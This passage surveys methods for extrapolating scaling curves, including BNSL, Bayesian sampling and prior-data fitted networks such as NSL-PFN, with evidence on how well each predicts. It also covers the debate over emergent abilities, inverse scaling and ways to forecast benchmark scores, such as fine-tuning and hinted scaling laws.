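Other recent work uses BNSL as a baseline for newer methods. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of networks that predict what a robot will see next, fits one-break versions of both BNSL and the unified formula. The fits use 47 checkpoints from models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, and the test uses 33 checkpoints from models with 4 billion and 8 billion. This is a harder test than the original benchmark because the largest test model has four times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit.

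*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a one-break BNSL to predict a language model's accuracy on a task from its average loss. BNSL describes how error changes as some quantity grows, so the method converts accuracy to error and uses the inverse of the loss as the scale. It also has to clip predicted accuracy to the range 0 to 1, because the formula can produce values outside it. The fit returns a single curve, with no estimate of the prediction's uncertainty.

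## Predictors that learn curve shapes and report uncertainty

Least squares returns one curve even when several curves fit the runs and give very different forecasts. In the earlier example of a sharp break at a scale of 10,000, a power law fitted to runs up to 1,000 forecasts an error of 0.25 at a scale of a million. The fit doesn't show that the broken curve, which matches those runs equally well, gives an error of 0.04 at that scale.

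A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to the possible errors at the target size. Here it might put 80% near 0.25 and 20% near 0.04. If the large run is worth its cost only when the error falls below 0.1, a developer using the best-fit curve alone would reject the run, while the distribution shows a 20% chance that it would be worthwhile. The distribution's average is 0.21, an error that neither curve predicts, so near a possible break a developer needs the whole distribution, not just its average.

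Bayesian methods calculate such a distribution from a prior, the probability assigned to each candidate curve before any measurements. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the measurements under that candidate, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% chance of a break and measures the error at a scale of 1,000 with 2% noise. If the break is the gradual one from the same example and the measurement falls exactly on its curve, its probability rises to 61%. If the break is sharp, its probability stays at 20%, because the curves with and without the break predict the same measurement. A forecast made below a sharp break therefore gives the break the same probability as the prior did.

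### Sampling the constants of a formula

A formula such as M2 describes infinitely many curves, so nobody can apply Bayes' rule to each one. The usual solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts with several sets of constants and repeatedly proposes small changes to them. It accepts most changes that make the constants more probable, given the prior and the measurements, and only some of those that make them less probable. After a warm-up period, the sets it visits are a sample of the plausible curves, and the spread of those curves at the target size gives the predictive distribution.

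In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) fitted M1 to M4 and BNSL in this way. They scored the distributions by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the measured error. Confident but wrong forecasts score very badly. On 16 double-descent curves from Nakkiran and colleagues, the average log-likelihood was −10.6 for M1, −0.3 for M4 and 1.25 for BNSL.

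M1 scored badly because none of its curves can rise. Sampling captures uncertainty in a formula's constants but not the possibility that the formula has the wrong shape, so all the sampled curves can give similar wrong forecasts.

BNSL curves can rise, but on the Caltech101 image tasks the sampled version had an average RMSLE of 0.18, twice that of the ordinary BNSL fit, and it varied widely between repeats. The prior for each constant was a broad bell curve centred on zero, which rules out few implausible curve shapes. When the last measurements were rising, the sampled curves tended to keep rising forever. Taking up to 20 times as many samples improved forecasts only marginally overall and made those from M1 and BNSL slightly worse.

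### Training a network to make the forecast

A prior-data fitted network, or PFN, replaces the sampling with a transformer that has already practised on synthetic curves. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random curve from the prior and add noise.
2. Cut the curve at some point and give the transformer only the part before the cut.
3. For each size after the cut, have the transformer divide 100% of probability among 1,000 ranges of error.
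4. Adjust its weights to put more probability on the range that contains the true value.

Minimising this loss brings the transformer's output as close as possible to the distribution that Bayes' rule would give for the same prior. To forecast a real curve, the developer feeds in the measured points and reads off the distribution after a single pass through the network, with no change to the weights. The prior can be any distribution that a program can sample curves from. MCMC needs a formula for the probability of each curve, which is hard to write down for curves assembled from random pieces.

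*Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced LC-PFN, the first PFN for extrapolation, which was designed for training curves. Its synthetic curves are weighted sums of a power law, an exponential curve and a logarithmic curve. These curves plot accuracy, and the prior accepts only those that end higher than they start. Each component can rise or fall, so a curve can dip temporarily, but the prior contains no breaks.

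LC-PFN approximated the correct distribution better than MCMC with the same prior and was more than 10,000 times faster. Adriaensen and colleagues also tested it on 20,000 real training curves from 53 datasets. When they used its forecasts to stop unpromising runs early, they found good models two to six times faster on 45 of the datasets.

### The synthetic curves behind NSL-PFN

Lee and colleagues built a PFN for scaling laws, NSL-PFN, whose prior includes breaks and rises. It draws from three families of curves:

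| Family | Shape | Where the cut can fall |
|---|---|---|
| Down | One falling segment | Anywhere |
| Down-down | Two to four falling segments | In the last segment |
| Down-up-down | A fall, a rise and another fall | In the rise or the final fall |

Each falling segment follows M4 or the version of M3 without a starting plateau, with random constants. The rising segment is S-shaped. The program picks random positions for the breaks, stretches each segment to a random height and adds noise. It then shifts each segment vertically to start where the previous one ended, and discards any curve that goes below zero. Unlike in BNSL, no constant controls how gradual a break is, so the slope can change abruptly where two segments meet.

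Training the network on 1.6 million of these curves took about 2.6 hours on one GPU. Unlike a BNSL fit, the network does not need a separate search for the number of breaks.

### What the cutting rule assumes

The last column of the table determines what NSL-PFN can forecast. The hidden part of a training curve never contains another break if the visible part ends in a fall, and always turns down again if the visible part ends in a rise. The network therefore learns to continue a fall and to predict that a rise will turn back down.

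In the earlier example, the error fell from 30% to 22%, rose to 27% and then fell to 15%. After the third run, a network trained this way should predict that the error will eventually fall, whereas a BNSL fit may extend the rise. If the forecast is made after the second run, the network should predict a continued fall and miss the peak, as a power law would. In Lee and colleagues' plots of real double-descent curves, only the forecast made before the error started to rise failed.

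They chose this rule deliberately, arguing that if any fall could end in an unseen break, almost anything could happen next and the forecasts would become too vague to be accurate. This is reasonable for a predictor scored on its average error, but it means that after a fall, the uncertainty band covers noise and uncertainty about the current segment and leaves out the chance of a new break. A developer who worries about a break has to add that chance separately.

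The same rule makes a forecast from the bottom of a dip too optimistic. In the earlier sequence of 20%, 20%, 15%, 20% and 19%, the first three runs end in a fall, so nothing in the network's input indicates the return to 20%.

The assumption that a rising error curve will eventually turn down is also questionable. Lee and colleagues say experience supports it, and it held for the double-descent curves, but in LCDB 1.1, which covers mostly classical methods, lasting rises were slightly more common than peaks. NSL-PFN's prior gives lasting rises zero probability, so its forecast for such a curve would be wrong with high confidence.

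### How the predictors compare

Lee and colleagues compared NSL-PFN with single best-fit curves, sampled fits and LC-PFN. The table gives the average RMSLE on four of their collections. The image tasks and BIG-Bench, a set of language tests, come from the benchmark used earlier for BNSL. ColPret contains loss curves from large language models.

| Predictor | 16 double-descent curves | 192 ColPret curves | 72 image tasks | 10 BIG-Bench tasks |
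|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.114 | 0.073 | 0.105 | 0.015 |
| M2 | 0.114 | 0.055 | 0.082 | 0.015 |
| M3 | 0.133 | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.009 |
| M4 | 0.091 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.012 |
| BNSL | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| LC-PFN | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.019 |
| NSL-PFN | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.020 |

NSL-PFN was the most accurate on the first three collections and the least accurate on BIG-Bench, where its typical error was more than twice that of M3. A sampled fit of M4 did slightly better than M3 there, at 0.008. M4 also beat NSL-PFN on translation and language modelling. The researchers suggest that these curves are so simple that a prior full of breaks and peaks makes the network less accurate.

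BNSL went from second best on double descent to worst on ColPret. The ColPret curves plot loss against the number of tokens a model has seen, and most models contribute only one or two curves, so these appear to be training curves made of successive checkpoints. That would explain why LC-PFN, which was designed for training curves, scored so close to NSL-PFN on ColPret. The result is weaker evidence of how either would do on a true learning curve.

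BNSL and M4 have nearly the same average error on the image tasks, although BNSL was the most accurate formula on 69% of them in its own benchmark. A few large misses, mainly on Caltech101, raise BNSL's average. A developer with only one curve to forecast may care more about the size of a bad miss than about how often a formula is the most accurate.

NSL-PFN's uncertainty estimates were also better than most. On double descent, its log-likelihood was 2.57, so it typically gave the measured errors almost four times the probability density that the sampled BNSL did. The researchers also compared how often the true error fell within a stated range with how often it should have. The mean squared gap on double descent was 0.083 for NSL-PFN, 0.150 for LC-PFN and 0.207 for the sampled BNSL. A squared gap of 0.083 corresponds to a typical gap of about 29 percentage points, so even the best ranges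 in the comparison were far from reliable on these curves.

### What the rising segments contribute

To find out which parts of the prior mattered, Lee and colleagues retrained the network with simpler ones. These are the RMSLE scores, with the language tasks combined into one average:

| Synthetic curves | Double descent | ColPret | Images | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 only | 0.131 | 0.035 | 0.064 | 0.026 |
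| M4 only | 0.058 | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.027 |
| M3 and M4 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| M3 and M4, with breaks | 0.051 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| M3 and M4, with breaks and rises | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.019 |

Adding rises to the prior cut the error on double descent by about a third but raised the error on language tasks by about a quarter. The prior affects every forecast, including those for curves that never rise. A developer with good reason to expect a smooth curve, for example because each model trains on its data only once, would do better with the simpler prior.

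A network trained only on falling curves with breaks scored 0.051 on double descent, close to BNSL's 0.047. Part of NSL-PFN's advantage over the fixed formulas therefore comes from learning which shapes are plausible, not only from being able to represent a peak.

### Are 16 double-descent curves a fair test?

Lee and colleagues designed the down-up-down family to reproduce double descent, and they cite the study that supplied the 16 test curves as their reason for including it. They also adjusted the prior by hand until its curves looked like real ones from various domains. So although the network never trained on a real curve, its designers knew what kind of curve it would be tested on. The 16 curves amount to fewer than 16 independent tests because they all come from one study and share a few datasets and network designs.

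The researchers offer some evidence that they did not tune the prior too closely. An automatic search adjusted it for 60 rounds and reduced the error only slightly, so the hand-made version could still be improved. However, the search changed only the constants of the falling segments, so it did not test the most important choice here, that every rise ends in a fall.

The size of NSL-PFN's lead over BNSL is also uncertain. The BNSL code the researchers obtained did not specify how to choose the number of breaks or which early runs to leave out, and nobody answered their follow-up questions. They tried four procedures, whose errors on double descent ranged from 0.038 to 0.099. They reported the one with an error of 0.047 because the one with 0.038 failed on some language tasks. Compared with 0.038, NSL-PFN's error is about 12% lower instead of 28%.

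The 16 curves are good evidence that NSL-PFN can follow a double-descent curve once the error has begun to rise. They can't be used to estimate how often error falls again after rising, because they were all chosen for having that shape. A fairer test would use peaks from other studies, include curves where the error rises and never falls again, and report forecasts made before the rise separately from those made after it.

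### Choosing the next run by its uncertainty

A predictive distribution can also help decide which size to train next. Lee and colleagues started with four measurements per curve and repeatedly added the point where the predictor was least confident, meaning that its most probable range of error had the lowest probability. They used a version of NSL-PFN also trained to fill gaps between measurements. Its forecasts for the remaining points were generally better than those of the sampled formulas and kept improving as points were added.

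This rule treats all runs as equally expensive. The least certain point is often the largest run, which is the one a developer hopes to avoid. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, take cost into account and measure uncertainty only at the target sizes. After each run, their method refits the formula from 64 starting points and keeps the different solutions that fit well. Uncertainty at the target has two parts: how far each solution could shift within the noise, and how much the solutions disagree with one another. Every possible next run then gets the score

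score = expected reduction in uncertainty at the target / cost^0.4

A run that costs 100 times as much must therefore promise about 6.3 times the reduction.

With the sharp break at 10,000, for example, a run at a scale of 5,000 can't distinguish the broken curve from the plain power law, since they differ there by less than 0.01%. At 20,000, the power law predicts an error of 0.37 and the broken curve 0.28, so one run with 2% noise would tell them apart. If compute is proportional to scale, this run takes a fiftieth as much as one at a million.

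Li and colleagues tested the method on 65 fitting problems from published language-model experiments. They scored the forecasts by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the target runs. On the Farseer runs, the method reached an R² of 0.93 with a tenth of the full budget, while fitting all the data gave 0.91. Starting with the runs that needed the least compute gave only 0.68 for the same budget. Using all the data can be worse because no formula is exactly right, and many small runs can pull the fit away from the trend at large sizes.

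The method compares only curves that its formula can produce. If the formula cannot produce a break, the solutions will not differ in whether or where one occurs, so the run at 20,000 will look no more useful than nearby runs. Li and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable when an abrupt transition is neither visible in the early runs nor part of the formula.

### Learning from real training runs

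The PFNs learn from synthetic curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a network, NeuNeu, on public records of real language models. NeuNeu forecasts what a model's accuracy on a test will be later in the same training run, so it extrapolates training curves.

NeuNeu has two inputs. The first is the list of accuracies measured so far, with the amount of compute between each pair of measurements. The second is the probability that the current model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Most scaling laws use only the average loss on such text, but two models with the same average can differ in which tokens they predict well. A small network compresses these probabilities, and a transformer combines them with the accuracies and outputs five values, including a median forecast and the limits of an 80% range.

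The training data came from models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 24 datasets and tested on 66 tasks. While training the network, the researchers randomly dropped 40% of the accuracy measurements so that it would learn to handle gaps.

For each new run, NeuNeu received the accuracies from the first 20% of training and predicted the rest. In the January 2026 version, its average error was 2.04 percentage points, compared with 3.29 for the baseline, an S-shaped logistic curve that converts average loss to accuracy. A later revision gives 1.99 points for NeuNeu and 3.56 for the baseline. The test runs included new seeds, a new dataset and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. NeuNeu also beat the logistic curves on 13 tasks it had not trained on, although the curves had been fitted to those tasks.

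The logistic curve was given the true future loss, which a developer would not have, but none of the new run's accuracies. A version of NeuNeu that used only the early accuracies did nearly as well as the full version on many tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, its error was 0.96 points, compared with 0.69 for the full version and 3.17 for the logistic curve. Much of NeuNeu's improvement over the logistic curve therefore seems to come from using the run's early accuracies.

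About 75% of the true accuracies fell within NeuNeu's 80% range, so the range was slightly too narrow. In predicting which of two runs would finish with the higher accuracy, NeuNeu was right 75.6% of the time and the logistic curve 63.3%.

One of the paper's main arguments for a neural network is that accuracy on some tasks falls with scale, or falls and then recovers, which a logistic curve cannot reproduce. NeuNeu can predict both rises and falls, but the paper does not score these tasks separately, so NeuNeu's advantage on them is unproven. The improvement also varied by task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, NeuNeu missed by 5.4 points and the logistic curve by 5.7, and in the paper's revised version a one-break BNSL did better than NeuNeu.

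Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, predict the final loss of a run before it starts. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on the results of 3,225 runs and their settings, including the optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The model predicts how far a run's final loss will be from a fitted Chinchilla law. The runs it learned from had at most 430 million parameters, and it was tested on larger runs with up to ten times the compute.

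The gain was much smaller on the larger models. For one of the two collections of runs, the predictor's average error within the range of trained sizes was 0.011, about a fifth of the Chinchilla law's 0.057. Beyond that range, its error was 0.017, 30% lower than the Chinchilla law's 0.024. The Chinchilla law gives the same forecast for well-tuned and badly tuned runs of the same size, so some of the gain comes from recognising poor settings rather than from extrapolating the trend.

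This predictor is poorly suited to finding a break. Zhang and colleagues removed unstable and non-converged runs from the data, and the predictor returns a single number with no range. The forecast also starts from a smooth law, so any sudden change at large sizes would have to come from the learned correction, which is trained only on small models.

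## Forecasting benchmark scores that jump

Many AI forecasts predict scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A score usually counts correct answers, so a jump in the score is a sudden drop in test error. Scores are harder to extrapolate than loss because small models often do no better than guessing, and their scores barely change with size.

### From compute to loss to score

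Training compute affects a benchmark score in three steps. More compute lowers the model's average loss on general text, usually along a smooth curve. This tends to lower its loss on the correct answers to the test questions, although a particular skill may improve much earlier or later than the average. The scoring rule then turns each answer into a mark. Either of the last two steps can make a smooth curve abrupt.

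Suppose each answer is ten tokens long and is scored by exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
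| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The first improvement removes three wrong tokens per answer and adds 11 points to the score, while the second removes only 1.5 but adds 49 points. On a 200-question test, the weakest model has an 82% chance of scoring zero, which would hide the little ability it has.

A developer who knows the scoring rule can partly undo its effect. The score is p¹⁰ and the loss per token is −ln p, so −ln(score) is ten times the loss. If the loss follows a power law, −ln(score) follows one with the same exponent. Suppose each model in the table is ten times larger than the one before. A straight line through the first two scores forecasts 21% for the third, while a power law in −ln(score) forecasts 49%, closer to the true 60%. But the second method requires a test large enough to measure a score of 0.1%.

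Multiple-choice tests have a different threshold, which the model passes when it gives the right option the highest probability. That probability can rise for a long time without changing the mark if a wrong option stays ahead.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples from published results. These are some of the training budgets at which scores first rose clearly above chance:

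| Task | Model family | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, all 57 topics | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context (telling apart senses of a word) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

A plateau in benchmark scores can be misleading. On Word in Context, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. PaLM later did better than chance with a broadly similar design and more compute.

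Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule causes most of these jumps, as in the ten-token example. They tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, scores on the longer answers stayed near zero and then jumped. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is roughly the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance.

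The models were also widely spaced in size. Only four sizes were available, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, was 26 times the size of the next largest. A score that rose gradually between those two sizes would still look like a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, where more than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier survey had identified appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two rules. In a more direct test, they kept the same models and changed the grading rule. LaMDA, a Google model family, no longer showed jumps on multiple-choice tasks under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

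Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks with jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among models whose scores were near chance. They argued that this improvement doesn't explain why the score jumps or predict the scale at which it will.

The strongest evidence that some thresholds are real comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested checkpoints on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and two language versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, scores stayed at guessing level until the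 loss fell to about 2.2.

For the two exam benchmarks, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option, which is continuous, and still found the threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards the level of an uninformed guess. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. The Brier score can therefore halve while the model learns nothing about the answers. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could have the same cause.

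The evidence for the 2.2 threshold comes from checkpoints of three long training runs. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models separately, but all of them scored close to chance on the four datasets. The value of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so a developer cannot apply it to another model's loss.

Two other results suggest that the scoring rule does not fully explain the jumps. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also saw thresholds with a probability-based measure, on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Zhao and colleagues had training runs that succeeded or failed depending on the seed, and they still found separate clusters when they replaced exact match with a continuous error.

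Changing the metric also has practical drawbacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because it determines whether the model is useful. A program with one wrong line may be useless even if 99% of its tokens are right. The paper adds that researchers may find the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump.

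A jump in a benchmark score is easier to forecast if something measurable in small models improves before the score does. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this happens for arithmetic, but Du and colleagues show that the obvious continuous measures may also stay flat until the score jumps.

### Scores that get worse before they improve

On some tasks, larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected eleven such tasks. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on these tasks and found that on six of them, accuracy fell with size and then recovered, so error rose to a peak and then fell.

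When a benchmark score falls and then rises with model size, the likely cause is a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one. Suppose a two-option question asks which statement is not true. The smallest models answer at random and score 50%. Medium-sized models usually choose the true statement, as if the word "not" were missing, and score 20%. The largest models answer the full question and score 90%. Extrapolating from the small and medium-sized models would predict almost no correct answers from the largest. This peak in error does not come from fitting noise, so there is no reason to expect that the stronger regularisation that removes double descent would also remove it.

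Accuracy that falls as models grow does not always recover. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest report, describes a task that tests whether models resist instructions hidden in the input, where accuracy first rose with model size and then fell. It also reports that GPT-4 did well on a task where its predecessors had got worse, but questions whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series. If its design or training differed substantially, its result is not another point on the same learning curve.

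The prompt also affects the shape of the scaling curve. With one worked example in the prompt, the curves for all the inverse-scaling tasks became U-shaped or flat. A score forecast therefore needs to specify the prompt as well as the model.

Opposite trends within a benchmark can also produce a plateau. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. Accuracy on hard questions fell and then rose, while accuracy on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. At first the two trends cancelled out. This invented example has equal numbers of easy and hard questions and a guessing level of 25%:

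| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Largest | 60% | 30% | 45% |

The overall score shows no sign of the coming jump, although accuracy on both groups of questions has been changing all along. Wu and Lo therefore propose fitting the groups separately and combining the forecasts. In the example, this would show that accuracy on hard questions had started to recover by the third model, but not that accuracy on easy questions was about to double, because accuracy on those was still falling. The developer must also sort the questions without using results from the models to be forecast, since the fit would then depend on the results it is meant to predict.

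Other researchers cluster tasks to isolate the predictable subsets, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes. The rest of the benchmark still needs a different forecasting method.

### How often scores are regular enough to predict

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) closely fit a simple law in which the score is a straight-line function of a transformed loss. The paper sorted the other 28 into five groups, based on whether their scores got worse, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend or suddenly improved.

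The shape also depended on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean scaling law in another. Both studies used models trained on some of the same text, but they differed in details such as the number of answer options. In one study, BoolQ scores appeared to have no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets appeared better.

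Other methods might predict more than 39% of the tasks. A sudden improvement may follow an S-shaped curve that a more flexible formula could fit, and larger tests might reveal a trend beneath the noise. Given the 39% figure, though, a developer should check each task before relying on a simple law.

### Finer measures and forecasts through loss

The most direct remedy is to measure small models more finely. A developer can use more questions, sample many answers to each one, or record the probability of the correct answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Sampling keeps the original scoring rule but takes a lot of compute when correct answers are rare. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, measuring that rate to within about 10% takes around a million.

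Probabilities take much less compute to measure, but they can reflect something different from the score. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ranked seven models by their loss on reference solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of academic questions. The models scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on the exam, and the loss predicted their order slightly worse than chance. This was a harder test than comparing sizes within one family, because the models came from different families and were nearly equal in ability.

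Two-step forecasting first predicts the large model's loss from its compute, then converts that loss into a score, usually with an S-shaped curve like the one used as a baseline for NeuNeu. The conversion assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. Du and colleagues found this for models trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues make the same assumption in their 2026 work on small-scale experiments and say that it requires keeping the training data fixed.

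The conversion can turn a small error in the loss into a large error in the score. In the ten-token example, raising the loss per token from 0.10 to 0.12 lowers the score from 37% to 30%. The conversion may also fail to transfer to other models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports that S-shaped curves and one-break BNSLs had about four times as much error on new model families as on new seeds of familiar models, even when given the true loss.

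Marin, an open research project, used the two-step method for Delphi, a series of language models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's documentation for one of the models, scores stay near chance below about 10^21 operations even while the probabilities of correct answers improve. Marin therefore extrapolated these probabilities and converted them into scores with a curve fitted to other developers' models. This avoids the need for useful scores from the small models, but it assumes that probabilities and scores are related in the same way in Delphi as in the other developers' models.

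*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2026) avoids the conversion by relating accuracy directly to the training budget, using only two constants for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. This law described the scores of models with up to 17 billion parameters. But according to van Adrichem and colleagues, this approach fits only models that already score above chance, so it cannot predict where a plateau ends.

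### Fine-tuning small models to find the threshold

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast where the plateau ends using models that are still on it. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models leave the plateau at a higher loss than the same models given only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data raises that loss further.

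They describe the score with a flat line followed by a slope:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss on general text, B is the score on the plateau, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise and A is how fast it rises. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tune small models on different amounts of data, fit both formulas together, then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose the score starts to rise at a loss of 2.30 with 8,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.20 with 1,000 and 2.09 with 125. With α = 1, the formula gives a threshold loss of about 1.93 for a five-example prompt.

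They tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open model series. They fitted the law to checkpoints of the model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. By leaving out the later checkpoints, they then measured how far ahead the method worked:

| Task | Compute at the threshold, relative to the largest run needed for the forecast |
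|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure comes from the earliest successful forecast, and a forecast using slightly more compute narrowly failed. A margin of 0.1 nats is also fairly wide. For Llama 2 on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, the researchers placed the threshold about 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model and estimated that reaching it would take about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats could change the required size by a factor of two or more. Meta released no Llama 2 model of that size, so the forecast remains untested.

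The method predicts where the score will start to rise but not how high it will go. It also needs training examples for the task, which may not exist for long tasks that combine many skills.

### Giving small models part of the answer

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the questions easier instead of training the models further. They give each model a hint whose strength they can adjust, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some words hidden. Without hints, the Delphi models scored near zero on GSM8K until training compute reached about 10^22 operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%.

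They fit one formula to all the model sizes and hint levels:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e^(−z))), with z = β1 C + β2 H + β3

C is the logarithm of compute to base 10, and H is the strength of the hint. F is the score on the plateau, while A and B are the upper and lower levels of the S-shaped curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. One unit of H has the same effect as β2/β1 tenfold increases in compute. If that ratio is 5, a model trained with 10^20 operations and given a hint of 0.4 should score the same as one trained with 10^22 operations and no hint. Hints therefore let small models provide information about the part of the curve that matters for the forecast.

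When extrapolated by more than a factor of ten on Delphi, one kind of written hint gave forecasts that were too low and the other gave forecasts that were too high, so averaging them helped. A third kind of hint worked better. At each token, it combined the small model's predictions with those of a stronger model that could see the solution. With this hint, Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 operations were enough to forecast the 10^23 model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. A standard S-shaped curve fitted to the scores without hints was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10^22 operations.

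They also tested written hints on released model families, using competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam. With only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the standard fit predicted that the largest would score nearly 100% on the mathematics test. The true score was 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across the families and benchmarks in their main comparison, including Delphi, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

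These results are promising, but the comparison favours hints in some ways. The standard fit is almost unconstrained when small models score near zero, so a two-step forecast would be a stronger competitor. The researchers also chose their formula after studying how scores varied across whole model families, including the large models they later held out. Training with one seed per budget, rather than several at most budgets, raised the average error on Delphi from 3.3 to 10.2 points across nine choices of fitting data.

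Hints also require a correct worked solution to every question. The formula assumes that help and compute are interchangeable at a constant rate, so if a large model acquires a skill that no hint can give a small one, the forecast will miss it.

### Forecasts checked against the finished model

A forecast published before the run is a stricter test than a back-test, because nobody can adjust the method to fit the result. Marin's forecast of the largest Delphi model's loss, published in advance, was within 0.2% of the result and used runs with at most 1/300 of the compute. *Meta Models* (2026) compared methods on seven large Delphi runs. Marin's forecasts missed the loss by 0.018 nats on average, while a Chinchilla law fitted to the small runs missed by 0.149. A learned predictor missed by only 0.009 on average, but by 0.032 on the largest run.

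Marin also published a forecast for a later model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active per token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the predicted loss as 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower. Both cases concern loss, which is easier to forecast than benchmark scores.

Published checks of score forecasts are less encouraging. Snell and colleagues could forecast only up to about four times the compute, which they contrast with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which reached about 1,000 times. But OpenAI was predicting tasks on which smaller models' scores had already risen above the plateau. According to the Google DeepMind report, OpenAI considered only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, which excludes the hardest cases.

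*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses measurements taken on expert solutions to forecast accuracy later in training. Its method extrapolated over an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing methods. The hinted forecast for Delphi covers a thousandfold increase, but van Adrichem and colleagues made it after the large model existed.

These tests are also modest in scale. The largest Delphi model used about a third as much compute as GPT-3 and a twenty-fifth as much as the PaLM model that first succeeded on Word in Context in 2022. The tests on released model families include newer models, but developers did not train those models as a controlled series, so differences in data or later training may account for some of the errors.

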